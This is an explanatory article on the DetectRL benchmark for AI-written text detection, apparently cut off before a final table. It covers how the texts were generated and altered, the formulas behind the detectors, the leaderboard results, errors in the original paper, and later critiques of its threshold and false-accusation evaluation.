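# DetectRL: a benchmark for detecting AI-written text that has been reworded, misspelled or mixed

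## What DetectRL tests and how its texts were made

AI-text detection is the task of deciding whether a person or a large language model (LLM) wrote a text. The question comes up with academic papers, news stories and online reviews. Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* that people answer it only slightly more accurately than chance. This has led to interest in automatic detectors and in benchmarks, which are fixed collections of texts of known origin with rules for scoring a detector on them.

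DetectRL is an English-language benchmark for detecting AI-written text. Wu, Zhan and five colleagues (2024), all at the University of Macau, presented it in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They suspected that detectors do well mainly on unaltered text, so most of the machine texts in the collection were altered after a model produced them, for example by rewording, misspelling or mixing in sentences from another source.

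### Detectors and how to score them

Detectors fall into two broad families. A zero-shot detector computes a statistic of the text and needs labelled examples only to decide where to draw the line. The simplest such statistic is the average log-likelihood. A language model, here called the scoring model, runs through the text and assigns each token (a word or a piece of one) a probability given the tokens before it. The detector then averages the logarithms:

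L = (1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Detectors treat a high average probability as evidence of machine text, since generators tend to pick words that other language models also rate as probable. More elaborate methods use the same probabilities. DetectGPT compares a text's probability with that of slightly altered copies, and Binoculars uses two models to compute the ratio of two measures of how surprising the text is. For most zero-shot detectors, Wu and colleagues used GPT-Neo-2.7B, a small open model that generated none of the texts, as the scoring model. They regard this as the realistic case because people checking a text seldom know which model wrote it, let alone have access to that model's probabilities. For the same reason, they left out watermarking, in which the generator adds a statistical signal to its output.

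A supervised detector is a classifier trained on labelled human and machine texts. DetectRL tests four of these, the base and large sizes of RoBERTa and of its multilingual relative XLM-RoBERTa, all trained on the benchmark's own training data. It also tests eleven zero-shot detectors.

Detectors of both families put out a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. Suppose a detector gives four machine texts the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four human texts 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. AUROC needs no threshold. It is the share of machine–human pairs in which the machine text has the higher score, here 13 of 16, or 81%. Chance is 50%, and a figure well below 50% means that the detector ranks the two classes the wrong way round. The remaining measures all depend on the threshold:

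| Threshold | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Youden's J | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | 50 | 67% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 50 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 50 | 80% |

The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of machine texts that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts it flags. Youden's J is the true-positive rate minus the FPR, and Wu and colleagues set each detector's threshold where J is largest. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is the fraction of flagged texts that are machine text. In this example, J is the same at all three thresholds, but F1 is highest at the lowest one, which wrongly flags half of the human texts. F1 can also look respectable for a detector that can't tell human from machine text. On a test set with equal numbers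 of each, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 67%.

In *RAID*, another benchmark from the same year, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) set each detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 5% of human texts, then measured how many machine texts it caught. They fixed the false-positive rate first because of the harm a false accusation can do. One commercial detector, ZeroGPT, could not get its false-positive rate below 16.9% at any threshold they tried. Wu and colleagues report AUROC and F1 as their main measures, with precision and recall in an appendix, so DetectRL does not directly show how a detector would perform under a strict limit on false accusations.

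### What earlier benchmarks left out

Wu and colleagues compare DetectRL with five earlier benchmarks, TuringBench, MGTBench, MULTITuDE, M4 and MAGE, which they criticise for using idealised test data. The builders of a typical dataset gave a model a question or opening that a person had also written from, kept the output unchanged, and asked detectors to tell the two texts apart. The older benchmarks covered many generators, domains and languages this way, but the procedure leaves out how people later revise the text, make typing errors or mix in their own sentences.

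The comparison table in *DetectRL* lists ten features, and DetectRL has all ten. The table credits all five predecessors with several domains and several generators, but only M4 with varied prompts. MGTBench and MAGE get partial credit for human revision, and none of the five gets any for mixed texts or altered human writing. Such tables tend to favour the benchmark whose creators chose the features, and their judgements are open to dispute. A similar table by Dugan and colleagues gives MGTBench full credit for adversarial attacks and does not count TuringBench or MULTITuDE as covering a range of domains.

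The table's more serious gap is RAID, which appeared in May 2024, five months before DetectRL, and is missing even from a version that Wu and colleagues revised in March 2025. RAID is far larger, with over 6 million texts from 11 generators in 8 domains, and it includes 11 attacks, among them misspelling, synonym swaps and paraphrase. It also seems to contain altered human text. Before any attack, the dataset has 509,014 machine texts and 14,971 human ones. The stated total of 6,287,820 is exactly twelve times their sum, which is what you would get if every text, human or machine, appeared once unaltered and once under each attack. So DetectRL was not the only benchmark to test detectors on tampered text. Unlike RAID, it includes prompts written to elicit a more human style, back-translation, polishing by an LLM, and texts of mixed origin. RAID varies how the generator picks its words and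 includes commercial detectors, neither of which DetectRL does.

On their conference slides, Wu and colleagues expand the "RL" in DetectRL as "Real-world LLM & Reinforcement Learning". Reinforcement learning means training a system by reward, but no detector in the benchmark learns this way. The term is only an analogy, because a harder benchmark should push detectors to improve, somewhat as rewards push a learning system. An earlier project page, *DetectEval* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), has the same aims and the same four tasks. *DetectRL-X* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) later extended the design to other languages.

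### How the texts were made

DetectRL starts from 11,200 human texts, 2,800 from each of four public collections: abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers; BBC news articles from XSum, a dataset for research on summarisation; stories from Writing Prompts, which members of an online community wrote in response to short cues; and reviews from Yelp. Wu and colleagues chose these domains because machine text is common in them and its misuse is risky. They used only material older than ChatGPT to keep chatbot writing out of the human texts. In the main text they date the arXiv abstracts to 2002–2017, but in the appendix they describe a collection of machine-learning papers from 2007 to 2020. The examples they print come from physics, which fits the first account better, and both ranges end well before ChatGPT.

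Four chat models from 2023 wrote the machine texts: OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, Google's PaLM-2-bison, Anthropic's Claude-instant and Meta's Llama-2-70b. Each wrote 700 texts per domain, so there are as many machine texts as human ones. In the baseline condition, called the direct prompt, each model received a cue and an instruction to write as many sentences as the human original had. The cue was the paper's title, the news article's summary, the story's writing prompt or the review's first sentence. All four models ran at temperature 1, which means they drew each next word from their unmodified probabilities. Using only this setting limits the test, because Dugan and colleagues found that a penalty on repeated words, another common setting, lowered detectors' accuracy by up to 38 points.

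Ten further conditions change either the prompt or the finished text. Wu and colleagues call these changes attacks, whether or not anyone means to evade a detector.

Prompt attacks change the request given to the generator. Few-shot prompting adds three human-written examples, which a keyword search retrieves. In ICO prompting, short for in-context example optimisation, the generator first compares human and machine examples and lists what distinguishes the human ones, then writes its text using that list. ICO is part of a published method that then substitutes words in the output, but Wu and colleagues dropped that step to keep prompting separate from perturbation.

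Paraphrase attacks reword a whole text and are meant to keep its meaning. DIPPER is an 11-billion-parameter paraphrasing model that lets users control vocabulary and the order of the content. Polishing means asking an LLM to improve a text's spelling, grammar, clarity and concision. For back-translation, the authors used Google Translate to translate each text into Chinese and back into English.

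Perturbation attacks make small changes to characters and words to simulate typing errors and light revision. They use three tools from research on fooling text classifiers. DeepWordBug alters characters, TextFooler swaps words for synonyms, and TextBugger does both. Wu and colleagues label TextBugger "sentence-level", though it only changes characters and words within sentences.

Data mixing comes in two versions. Multi-LLM mixing combines sentences from all four generators into one text. LLM-centred mixing starts from one machine text and replaces a random quarter of its sentences with sentences from the corresponding human text. This required every text in the collection to have at least four sentences.

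| Condition | Machine texts | Human texts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt / untouched original | 11,200 | 11,200 |
| Few-shot prompt | 11,200 | – |
| ICO prompt | 11,200 | – |
| DIPPER paraphrase | 11,200 | 11,200 |
| Polishing by an LLM | 11,200 | 11,200 |
| Back-translation | 11,200 | 11,200 |
| Character-level perturbation | 11,200 | 11,200 |
| Word-level perturbation | 11,200 | 11,200 |
| Sentence-level perturbation | 11,200 | 11,200 |
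| Multi-LLM mixing | 11,200 | – |
| LLM-centred mixing | 11,200 | 11,200 |

DetectRL's LLM-centred mixing replaces a quarter of the sentences in a machine text with human ones. The text still counts as machine-written because the model wrote most of it. Every text is labelled either human or machine, so a detector that calls such a mixture human is counted as wrong. *M4GT-Bench* (2024) has a task on mixed texts in which the detector must find the word where human and machine writing meet. DetectRL's mixtures have no single meeting point because the human sentences are scattered through the text, and Wu and colleagues concede that the mixed texts are often incoherent.

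Finally, DetectRL includes versions of its texts cut to different lengths at sentence boundaries. These fall into 18 length bands, each 20 words wide, up to 360 words. Each band holds 900 texts.

### One abstract through the conditions

Wu and colleagues print most versions of one arXiv abstract. The original, from *The Resolvent Algebra* (Buchholz and Grundling, 2007), is about the mathematics of quantum mechanics. Buchholz and Grundling write that a standard tool, the Weyl algebra, "frequently causes difficulties in applications", and they propose a replacement.

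In the human-written abstract, character-level perturbation turns "algebraic version" into "algebraec ersion" and "observables" into "obervables", which could pass for hasty typing. Word-level perturbation is less realistic. It changes the Weyl algebra to the "Weyl math", difficulties to "hardship", and physically interesting laws to "physically outstanding" ones. Nobody who understood the abstract would revise it this way, so word-level perturbation is a doubtful stand-in for human revision, at least in technical prose. The sentence-level version has one misspelling ("algera") and one odd synonym ("devising" for "formulation").

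The polished version reads smoothly and says that the Weyl algebra "often poses challenges in applications". Much of its wording now comes from an LLM, but DetectRL still classes the text as human. The DIPPER version changes the order of the original abstract far more than its wording. It opens with the new algebra instead of the faults of the old one, but it consists of Buchholz and Grundling's second sentence, lightly reworded, and their next two, almost word for word.

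Back-translation, in this case into Chinese and back into English, garbled one of the examples printed in DetectRL. "Canonical commutation relations" became "specification exchange algebra", the Weyl algebra became "Weldid numbers", and the bounded functions of the Hamiltonian (the operator for a system's energy) became "Hamilton, Hamilton (Limited)". DetectRL used BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, to check that translated texts stayed close to their sources, but this one still got through. It may be an extreme case, since specialist vocabulary is hard for translation systems. However, back-translation was the hardest single condition for zero-shot detectors, and if many of the texts are this garbled, part of the difficulty is that they no longer resemble competent English from any source.

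PaLM-2-bison wrote its direct-prompt abstract from the title alone. The abstract calls the resolvent algebra "a new mathematical structure" with "a powerful framework for studying quantum systems", and describes the resolvent as the inverse of the energy operator. This is wrong, because Buchholz and Grundling build their algebra from the resolvents of the canonical operators. The human and machine texts of a pair therefore differ in substance as well as style. Mixed texts are incoherent as a result, since a real sentence about the Weyl algebra would land in the middle of an invented abstract about something else. The alterations affect the machine text as they did the human one. Word-level perturbation turns "It is based on the idea" into "He is based on the thought", and back-translation turns the inverse of the energy operator into "the countdowner counts", probably because the Chinese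 word for a reciprocal can also mean counting down.

### The four tasks and the sample counts

DetectRL uses these texts in four tasks. Task 1, in-domain robustness, trains and tests a detector on a single domain, generator or type of attack at a time. For each domain or generator, a supervised detector typically trains on about 26,000 texts, while a zero-shot detector uses 2,008 to set its threshold. Both are then tested on the same test set of 2,008 texts. These domain and generator sets also include texts altered by various attacks, so a detector's score on Claude-instant, for example, does not measure how well it detects Claude-instant's unaltered output.

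Task 2, generalisation, tests a detector on kinds of text it was not trained on. For instance, a classifier trained on news is tested on abstracts, stories and reviews. This is closer to how people use a detector they have bought or downloaded, which they apply to any text they receive.

Task 3 tests how text length affects detection. In one part, detectors train on each 20-word length band in turn and are tested on texts of 160 to 180 words. In the other part, they train on that middle band and are tested on all the others.

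Task 4 applies the attacks to the human texts instead of the machine texts. The human texts are paraphrased, perturbed or mixed with machine sentences, while the machine texts stay as the generator wrote them. Wu and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a person makes spelling mistakes or takes help from an AI system. The attack comparisons in Task 1 and Task 4 therefore each alter only one class of text.

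The stated size of the dataset does not match the paper's statistics table. Wu and colleagues give 235,200 texts, of which 100,800 are human and 134,400 machine. But the cells of their table, which is condensed in the table of conditions above, add up to 89,600 human texts and 123,200 machine texts, or 212,800 in total. Each class is short by 11,200, the number of unaltered texts in it. The most likely explanation is that Wu and colleagues counted the unaltered texts twice. Their prose gives 11,200 unaltered human texts plus 89,600 altered ones, but in the table 89,600 is the total for all human texts, including the unaltered ones. A column missing from the printed table would leave the same gap, but their itemised list of machine texts also adds up to 123,200 and has no extra item.

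The figure of 401,184 texts for the data-mixing training set in Task 1 must also be a misprint, since it is larger than the whole dataset on either count. These errors matter little for the scores, which mostly come from test sets of 2,000 to 6,000 texts. A re-examination in 2026 found wrong labels on individual records, which is a more serious problem.

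## How detectors scored on altered machine text

On DetectRL's leaderboard, all four supervised detectors average above 90 out of 100. The best zero-shot detector averages just under 80, and most of the others fall below 65. Many zero-shot detectors did worse than chance on machine text with small spelling or word changes, largely because of how they compute their scores.

### How the detectors compute a score

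Log-rank is a close relative of the mean log-likelihood L. It uses each token's position in the scoring model's list of candidates instead of the token's probability. If rᵢ is the position of token i, with 1 for the most probable candidate, then

R = −(1/n) · Σ log rᵢ

A text made entirely of the scoring model's first choices has R = 0, and less predictable text has a lower R. Detectors treat a high R as evidence of machine text. An older method, Rank, averages the positions without taking logarithms.

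Fast-DetectGPT compares a text with alternatives that a model could have written in its place. A reference model draws a substitute for every token, given the original words before it, and repeats this many times. The scoring model then gives the log-probability of the real text, log p(x), and of each set of substitutes. With μ and σ as the mean and standard deviation over the substitutes, the score is

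D = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

This quantity, the conditional probability curvature, is high when the text sits near a local peak of probability, as machine text tends to. DetectGPT's score has the same form, but its alternatives are copies of the text in which another model has rewritten short passages. Wu and colleagues used GPT-Neo-2.7B as the scoring model for both detectors, GPT-J-6B as Fast-DetectGPT's reference model, and T5-small to rewrite passages for DetectGPT. T5-small is the smallest model in its family, and clumsy rewriting may be one reason for DetectGPT's poor results.

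Binoculars divides the logarithm of a text's perplexity by the logarithm of its cross-perplexity:

B = log PPL / log X-PPL

log PPL = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

log X-PPL = −(1/n) · Σᵢ Σᵥ q(v | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) · log p(v | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here p and q are the probabilities from two language models, and v runs over every token in the vocabulary. The numerator measures how improbable the actual words are under the first model. The denominator measures how improbable the second model's predictions are under the first, which corrects for topics that make any continuation hard to predict. A low B suggests machine text. Wu and colleagues do not name the two models they used. If they kept the method's defaults, two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Falcon, Binoculars' lead may come partly from using larger scoring models than its rivals.

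Two other zero-shot detectors use GPT-4o-mini. Revise-Detect has the model revise the text and treats small changes as a sign of machine writing. DNA-GPT cuts off the end of the text, has the model continue what remains, and compares the continuation with the original ending.

A fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier uses no such hand-made statistic. The network turns a text x into a list of numbers h(x), from which it computes a probability:

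P(machine | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h(x) + b)))

Training adjusts w, b and the network to bring P close to 1 for machine texts and close to 0 for human texts. Wu and colleagues made three passes over the training data, using a single random seed.

### The leaderboard

The leaderboard average is the unweighted mean of 13 columns, four of AUROC scores and nine of F1 scores. RoBERTa-base's scores sum to 1,209.28, so its average is 93.02. The table lists ten of the 15 detectors and includes three of the 13 columns.

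| Detector | Average | Attacks (AUROC) | Across domains (F1) | Test length (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 93.02 | 99.56 | 83.00 | 74.00 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-base | 91.71 | 98.49 | 75.97 | 73.83 |
| RoBERTa-large | 91.49 | 99.87 | 77.20 | 85.23 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 90.59 | 99.31 | 76.14 | 79.83 |
| Binoculars | 79.61 | 85.05 | 77.47 | 74.34 |
| Revise-Detect. | 64.13 | 70.89 | 54.50 | 67.96 |
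| Log-rank | 62.48 | 68.52 | 55.10 | 59.74 |
| Log-likelihood | 61.83 | 67.97 | 53.37 | 59.28 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 55.33 | 60.70 | 48.35 | 55.08 |
| DetectGPT | 29.05 | 36.19 | 11.54 | 34.69 |

This average of AUROC and F1 is hard to interpret. Unlike AUROC, F1 has no fixed chance level. An uninformative detector can get an F1 anywhere from 0 to about 67, depending on how many texts it flags, so the average has no fixed chance level either. Six of the 13 columns also come from tests that used the same kind of text for training and testing, which favours supervised detectors.

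Some leaderboard scores differ from the paper's detailed results. Binoculars' AUROC across attacks is 85.05 on the leaderboard but 88.53 in the attack table. Fast-DetectGPT's is also lower on the leaderboard (60.70 versus 68.58), while RoBERTa-large's is higher (99.87 versus 97.75). Using the detailed figures would raise Binoculars' overall average by less than a point, so its rank would not change.

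The paper's text has a similar problem. Wu and colleagues write that zero-shot detectors averaged 72.80 AUROC on direct prompts and that none exceeded 90, but their table lists Binoculars at 94.87. The average is exactly 72.80 if one leaves out Binoculars, Revise-Detect. and DNA-GPT and takes Fast-DetectGPT's score from another of their tables. They probably wrote the passage before adding those three detectors to the comparison.

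### Scores by type of alteration

The next table gives the mean AUROC of the eleven zero-shot detectors on each kind of machine text. The means for the five broad types are recalculated from the individual scores because the paper's averages are off by up to 1.1 points.

| Type | Mean AUROC | Mean AUROC by version |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 77.7 | – |
| Prompt attack | 75.7 | few-shot 75.9; ICO 74.6 |
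| Paraphrase | 62.0 | DIPPER 78.6; polishing 68.7; back-translation 30.4 |
| Perturbation | 39.2 | character 38.0; word 39.7; sentence-level 42.1 |
| Mixing | 59.5 | several generators 78.8; human sentences added 64.5 |

Asking a generator for more human-like writing made little difference to detectors' scores. The paraphrase average combines very different results. Paraphrasing with DIPPER did not lower the mean score, polishing by an LLM lowered it by about nine points, and back-translation lowered it to far below chance. Mixing sentences from several generators had no effect, which makes sense because every sentence is still machine text.

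The AUROC for mixing as a whole, 59.5, is lower than the AUROCs for its two versions, 78.8 and 64.5. The AUROC for a pool of machine texts should lie between those for its parts if the human texts are comparable, so the test set for mixing must differ in some way from the sets for its two versions. Wu and colleagues do not explain how.

Rank has an AUROC of 8.04 on perturbed text, which means that, given one human and one machine text, it rates the machine text as more human about 92% of the time. Rank averages the position of each token in the scoring model's list of predictions, so one typing error can outweigh the rest of the text. Suppose each of five tokens is the model's second most likely token, with a probability of 0.25, and a misspelling turns one of them into a token with a probability of 0.0001 and position 20,000. The average position jumps from 2 to about 4,000, while the mean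 log-likelihood falls from −1.39 to −2.95. Log-rank reduces the jump by taking the logarithm of each position, and its AUROC on perturbed text is 37.71.

Reversing the Rank detector's verdicts would give an AUROC of 92 on perturbed text but would lower its AUROC on unaltered text from 83.50 to 16.5. Someone checking a text of unknown origin would not know whether to reverse the verdict.

Unlike the other detectors, Entropy, which measures how uncertain the scoring model is at each word, scores higher on back-translated text (79.77) than on direct prompts (26.47). Wu and colleagues say that low entropy indicates machine text, but they appear to have scored high entropy as machine text instead. Reversing the scores would give 20.23 on back-translated text and 73.53 on direct prompts, in line with the other detectors. It would also raise the zero-shot mean on direct prompts to 82.0 and lower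 it on perturbed text to 35.9, so the effect of perturbation is probably larger than the table shows.

F1 can be misleading when a detector reverses the ranking, scoring human text as more machine-like than machine text. For a badly reversed detector, the highest Youden's J is often close to zero, at a threshold that flags nothing or everything. Flagging nothing gives an F1 of 0, and flagging everything gives 66.68 on these test sets. Entropy's F1 rises from 0 on few-shot text to 66.68 on ICO text without any real improvement in detection, since its AUROC is similar on both (23.38 and 28.88).

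### Domain, generator and length

Zero-shot detectors did worse on formal text than on informal text. Their mean AUROC was 47.7 on news and 59.1 on scientific abstracts, but 65.5 on stories and 66.1 on reviews. DetectGPT varied most, from 12.21 on news to 58.95 on stories. In discussing these results, Wu and colleagues also say that formal text is harder, but their introduction lists informal writing among the things that undermine detectors.

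Differences between generators are just as large. Binoculars scores 88.14 on GPT-3.5-turbo, 93.30 on PaLM-2-bison and 96.64 on Llama-2-70b, but only 55.15 on Claude-instant, which is barely above chance. Zero-shot detectors average 43.8 on Claude-instant and 60.5 to 68.3 on the other generators. Wu and colleagues suspect that differences in the models' data, architecture and training are the cause, but they could not check because most of the models are closed. All four generators' sets contain a similar mix of alterations, so the alterations alone are unlikely to explain the gap.

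A zero-shot detector can also fail simply because its threshold was set on unsuitable texts. When Wu and colleagues set Fast-DetectGPT's threshold on Claude-instant's texts, its average F1 across the four generators was 0.34, compared with between 47 and 51 when they used the other generators' texts.

Zero-shot detectors improved steadily as test texts got longer, as expected for scores that average over tokens. Supervised detectors trained on texts of 160 to 180 words improved quickly up to that length, then declined slightly. In this test, RoBERTa-base had an F1 of 74.00, slightly lower than Binoculars' 74.34.

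Wu and colleagues also conclude that shorter training texts make better detectors, with 60 to 80 words as the ideal length. This is puzzling for zero-shot detectors, because their training texts only set the threshold, so AUROC should stay the same for a fixed test set. Yet in the graph, which is captioned as showing AUROC, zero-shot detectors get worse as training texts get longer. Either the graph shows a different measure, such as F1, or something else changed between the runs.

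### How robust are the supervised detectors?

Wu and colleagues describe supervised detectors as robust to every type of attack. In the main attack test, all four supervised detectors had an AUROC above 96 in every condition, but they had trained on the type of alteration they were tested on. A classifier trained on misspelled machine texts and clean human texts can do well partly by learning to label misspelled text as machine-written.

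The generalisation tests are more demanding. These are RoBERTa-base's F1 scores when the training and test alterations differ:

| Trained on | Prompt attack | Paraphrase | Perturbation | Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 95.73 | 94.91 | 64.32 | 89.07 |
| Prompt attack | 97.18 | 94.98 | 86.18 | 92.92 |
| Paraphrase | 93.66 | 98.26 | 78.81 | 89.38 |
| Perturbation | 87.01 | 91.46 | 98.66 | 91.38 |
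| Mixing | 93.46 | 91.93 | 95.26 | 93.64 |

When trained only on unaltered output, the classifier falls to 64.32 on perturbed text, slightly less than it would get by flagging everything. If it still flags almost no human text, it misses about half of the perturbed machine texts. But it still performs well on paraphrase and prompt attacks it has not trained on, and training on mixed texts transfers to perturbed text. The claim of robustness therefore holds for many unfamiliar alterations, but not for the case that seems most likely in practice, a detector trained on clean model output and used on text with errors.

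Detectors have even more trouble with new domains. When trained on news, RoBERTa-base scores between 67 and 72 on the other three domains. Its leaderboard score of 83.00 across domains includes the four cases where the training and test domains are the same, all close to 100. Without them, its mean is 77.4. Binoculars, the best zero-shot method, averages about 77.2 after the same adjustment, so RoBERTa-base, the leaderboard's best detector, has almost no advantage over it outside its training domain.

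Its results on new generators depend on which generator supplied the training texts. It scores 62.90 on Claude-instant after training on GPT-3.5-turbo, but 93.43 after training on PaLM-2-bison. Even when trained and tested on Llama-2-70b, RoBERTa-large has an AUROC of only 86.72, while the smaller RoBERTa-base has 99.84. The results come from only one random seed, so they can't show whether model size or a bad training run caused this gap.

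### Later detectors

Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), a different research group, tried to improve existing zero-shot detectors in *Beyond Raw Detection Scores*. They observed that neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores and that scores fluctuate most at the start of a text. Their correction treats each token's score as a provisional probability that the token is machine-written. It then adjusts these probabilities ten times based on the neighbouring tokens, using four learned weights, and gives less weight to roughly the first 30 tokens. The method uses a Markov random field, a mathematical model in which each item depends directly only on its neighbours. An isolated misspelling should affect the result less, because the words around it still look machine-written.

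They learned the weights from unaltered Llama-2-70b text and tested on altered text from three of DetectRL's generators, leaving out Claude-instant. The AUROC figures are means over the three:

| Detector | Character perturbation: before | After | Back-translation: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 33.44 | 75.58 | 15.93 | 54.20 |
| Log-rank | 62.00 | 81.84 | 44.72 | 51.37 |
| Log-likelihood | 61.12 | 77.67 | 43.93 | 48.12 |
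| Fast-DetectGPT | 36.89 | 46.42 | 30.23 | 42.13 |
| DNA-GPT | 63.40 | 66.21 | 63.84 | 64.67 |

DetectGPT's gain on character perturbation is the largest, though simply reversing its original ranking would have given 66.56. The correction does more than reverse the ranking, since it also raised DetectGPT's mean in the main comparison across generators from 48.60 to 72.95. Back-translation remains hard, perhaps because it changes words throughout a text and leaves few reliable neighbours. These scores are not directly comparable with the original ones, because Wu, Cheung and colleagues used GPT-2 as the scoring model and left out the hardest generator. It is also unclear whether the first test altered characters or words, because they list DeepWordBug, DetectRL's character-level tool, in their table but call the test word perturbation in their text.

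*Non-Parametric Machine Text Detection via Multi-View Gaussian Processes* (Khan and Andrews, 2026) describes a detector that uses writing style, word probabilities, and simple counts such as the number of sentences. Each kind of evidence has its own Gaussian process classifier, whose output moves towards 50% when a text is unlike its training examples. A final step weighs the three outputs. The detector learned from just 32 human and 32 machine texts, with the machine texts drawn from every type of attack except the one in the test.

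The AUROC scores here cover only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of human texts. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On perturbed text, the new detector scored 0.758, against 0.572 for Binoculars and 0.603 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on the same 64 texts. The closest rivals were RADAR, a classifier trained against a paraphrasing model, and ReMoDetect, which builds on models that predict human preferences. Both scored 0.634. On paraphrased text, the new detector scored 0.804 and ReMoDetect 0.754. On prompt attacks, it scored 0.809, about the same as Binoculars at 0.805. The RoBERTa result supports the doubts about unfamiliar perturbations, but a classifier trained on 64 texts is weak evidence about one trained on thousands.

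Khan and Andrews also compare ways to combine the evidence in a separate test. There they report that the same design has an ordinary AUROC of 97.70 on perturbed text and a restricted score of 0.862, which is higher than the 0.758 in their main results. They do not state how many training texts this comparison used.

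## Altered human text, false accusations and mislabelled records

The attack tests so far compared altered machine text with untouched human text. But people also mistype, translate and polish their own writing, and a detector that mistakes the result for machine text may get someone wrongly accused. In DetectRL's fourth task, Wu and colleagues altered only the human texts.

### How the scores changed

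The table gives mean AUROC for the eleven zero-shot detectors and the four supervised ones. The last column repeats the zero-shot means from the earlier tests, which applied the alterations to the machine text.

| Alteration | Zero-shot, human text altered | Supervised, human text altered | Zero-shot, machine text altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.67 | 99.42 | 77.7 |
| Paraphrase | 69.72 | 86.95 | 62.0 |
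| Perturbation | 87.89 | 99.98 | 39.2 |
| Mixing | 73.96 | 98.26 | 59.5 |

Spelling errors and word swaps made human text easier to tell from machine text, although the same changes to machine text had made zero-shot detectors perform worse than chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that human texts "may inherently contain more adversarial features", which detectors use to recognise them, and that altering the text makes these features more pronounced.

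A misspelling is improbable in any text, so it makes any text look less machine-like. This is enough to explain why perturbing human texts helps detectors while perturbing machine texts hurts them. Rank, for example, scores 8.04 when the machine texts are perturbed and 99.63 when the human texts are. The average understates the gain because it includes a 3.37 from Entropy, whose scores appear to be reversed. With Entropy's scores flipped, the zero-shot mean on perturbed human text would be 96.4.

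Using this result to improve detection would require misspelling only the human texts, and so already knowing which texts are human. It is therefore hard to see how perturbations could "enhance current detection capabilities", as Wu and colleagues suggest in their introduction.

The supervised score of 99.98 should be read with the same caution as the Task 1 scores, because the classifiers may have learned little more than to label misspelled text as human. In Task 1, where they averaged 97.22 on perturbed machine text, the opposite rule of labelling misspelled text as machine-written would have worked.

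Mixing machine sentences into human text lowered the performance of zero-shot detectors by only 3.7 points on average, and DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT account for about four-fifths of that loss. Wu and colleagues attribute the small effect to the complexity of human writing, but the incoherence of the mixed texts may matter more. A sentence taken from another text is hard to predict from the words before it, which makes the mixed text look less machine-like. This offsets the predictability of a machine sentence added to human text, but strengthens the effect of a human sentence added to machine text.

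Only paraphrasing substantially lowered the supervised detectors' mean F1, from 97.89 to 79.19. Polishing by an LLM is a likely cause, since the LLM supplies much of the wording, but Wu and colleagues give no separate scores for the three paraphrase methods. Mislabelled data may also have contributed.

### One-sided and two-sided evaluation

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, object to altering one class at a time. Let S be a detector's score, H and M the unaltered human and machine texts, and Hₐ and Mₐ the same texts after alteration a. They define two measures:

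One-sided: AUROC₁(a) = AUROC(S(H), S(Mₐ))

Two-sided: AUROC₂(a) = AUROC(S(Hₐ), S(Mₐ))

DetectRL's Task 1 uses the one-sided measure. Task 4 uses the same design with the classes exchanged, comparing Hₐ with M. Neither task shows how well a detector works when everyone, including people who use an LLM to write for them, runs their text through the same translation or editing tool.

Shill and Nandi also object to how DetectRL sets its thresholds. They say Wu and colleagues choose a new threshold for each condition, the one that gives the highest Youden's J. Suppose a detector scores unaltered human texts between 0.1 and 0.4 and machine texts between 0.7 and 0.9, and the threshold is 0.45. If polishing raises all the human scores to between 0.5 and 0.6, the detector flags every human text. With a new threshold of 0.65 for the polished condition, it flags none of them, and F1 stays at 100%. AUROC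 also stays at 100%, because every machine text still scores higher than every human one. A university that had set its threshold at 0.45 before its students began polishing their essays would accuse all of them, but these errors would not lower either measure.

It is less clear which texts Wu and colleagues used to choose the thresholds. Shill and Nandi say they used the evaluation set itself, which would inflate the F1 scores. Wu and colleagues list a separate set of texts for choosing thresholds, and in the generalisation tests the threshold clearly came from other texts, because Fast-DetectGPT's F1 depended heavily on which generator had supplied them. For Task 4, neither the paper nor the front page of its code repository specifies the data, though the front page lists a separate evaluation script for that task. The objection about false accusations holds in either case, as long as the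 texts used to set the threshold had the same alterations as the texts under test.

Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025), in *Beyond Easy Wins*, had already argued that people who use a detector must fix the threshold in advance, without knowing where a text came from. Their benchmark, SHIELD, finds the best Youden threshold in each condition and records the false-positive rate there. If σ is the standard deviation of those rates, the stability score is

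SFD = exp(−λσ), with λ = 10 · ln 2

so each ten points of standard deviation halves the score. A detector with a false-positive rate of 5% in one condition and 25% in another has σ = 0.1 and a stability of 0.5. This penalises detectors whose error rates swing from one condition to the next. But SHIELD still refits the threshold each time, so the score does not tell a user how many people a fixed threshold would accuse.

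### Detection at a fixed 1% false-positive rate

Shill and Nandi drew 1,440 human and 720 machine texts from DetectRL, spread evenly over its four domains, together with six altered versions of each. They set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on half of the unaltered human texts and checked it on the other half, where the detectors flagged 0.9% on average. They used the same thresholds for all the altered texts.

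The nine detectors tested were Binoculars, three versions of Fast-DetectGPT with different scoring models, log-likelihood, log-rank, RADAR, a RoBERTa classifier trained on an older collection of ChatGPT answers, and Lastde, which treats the sequence of token probabilities as a time series. None had been trained on DetectRL, so the results don't directly measure how the four classifiers at the top of its leaderboard would perform.

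The next table gives the percentage of texts each detector flagged at this threshold. It leaves out two of the nine detectors, the versions of Fast-DetectGPT with the smallest scoring models.

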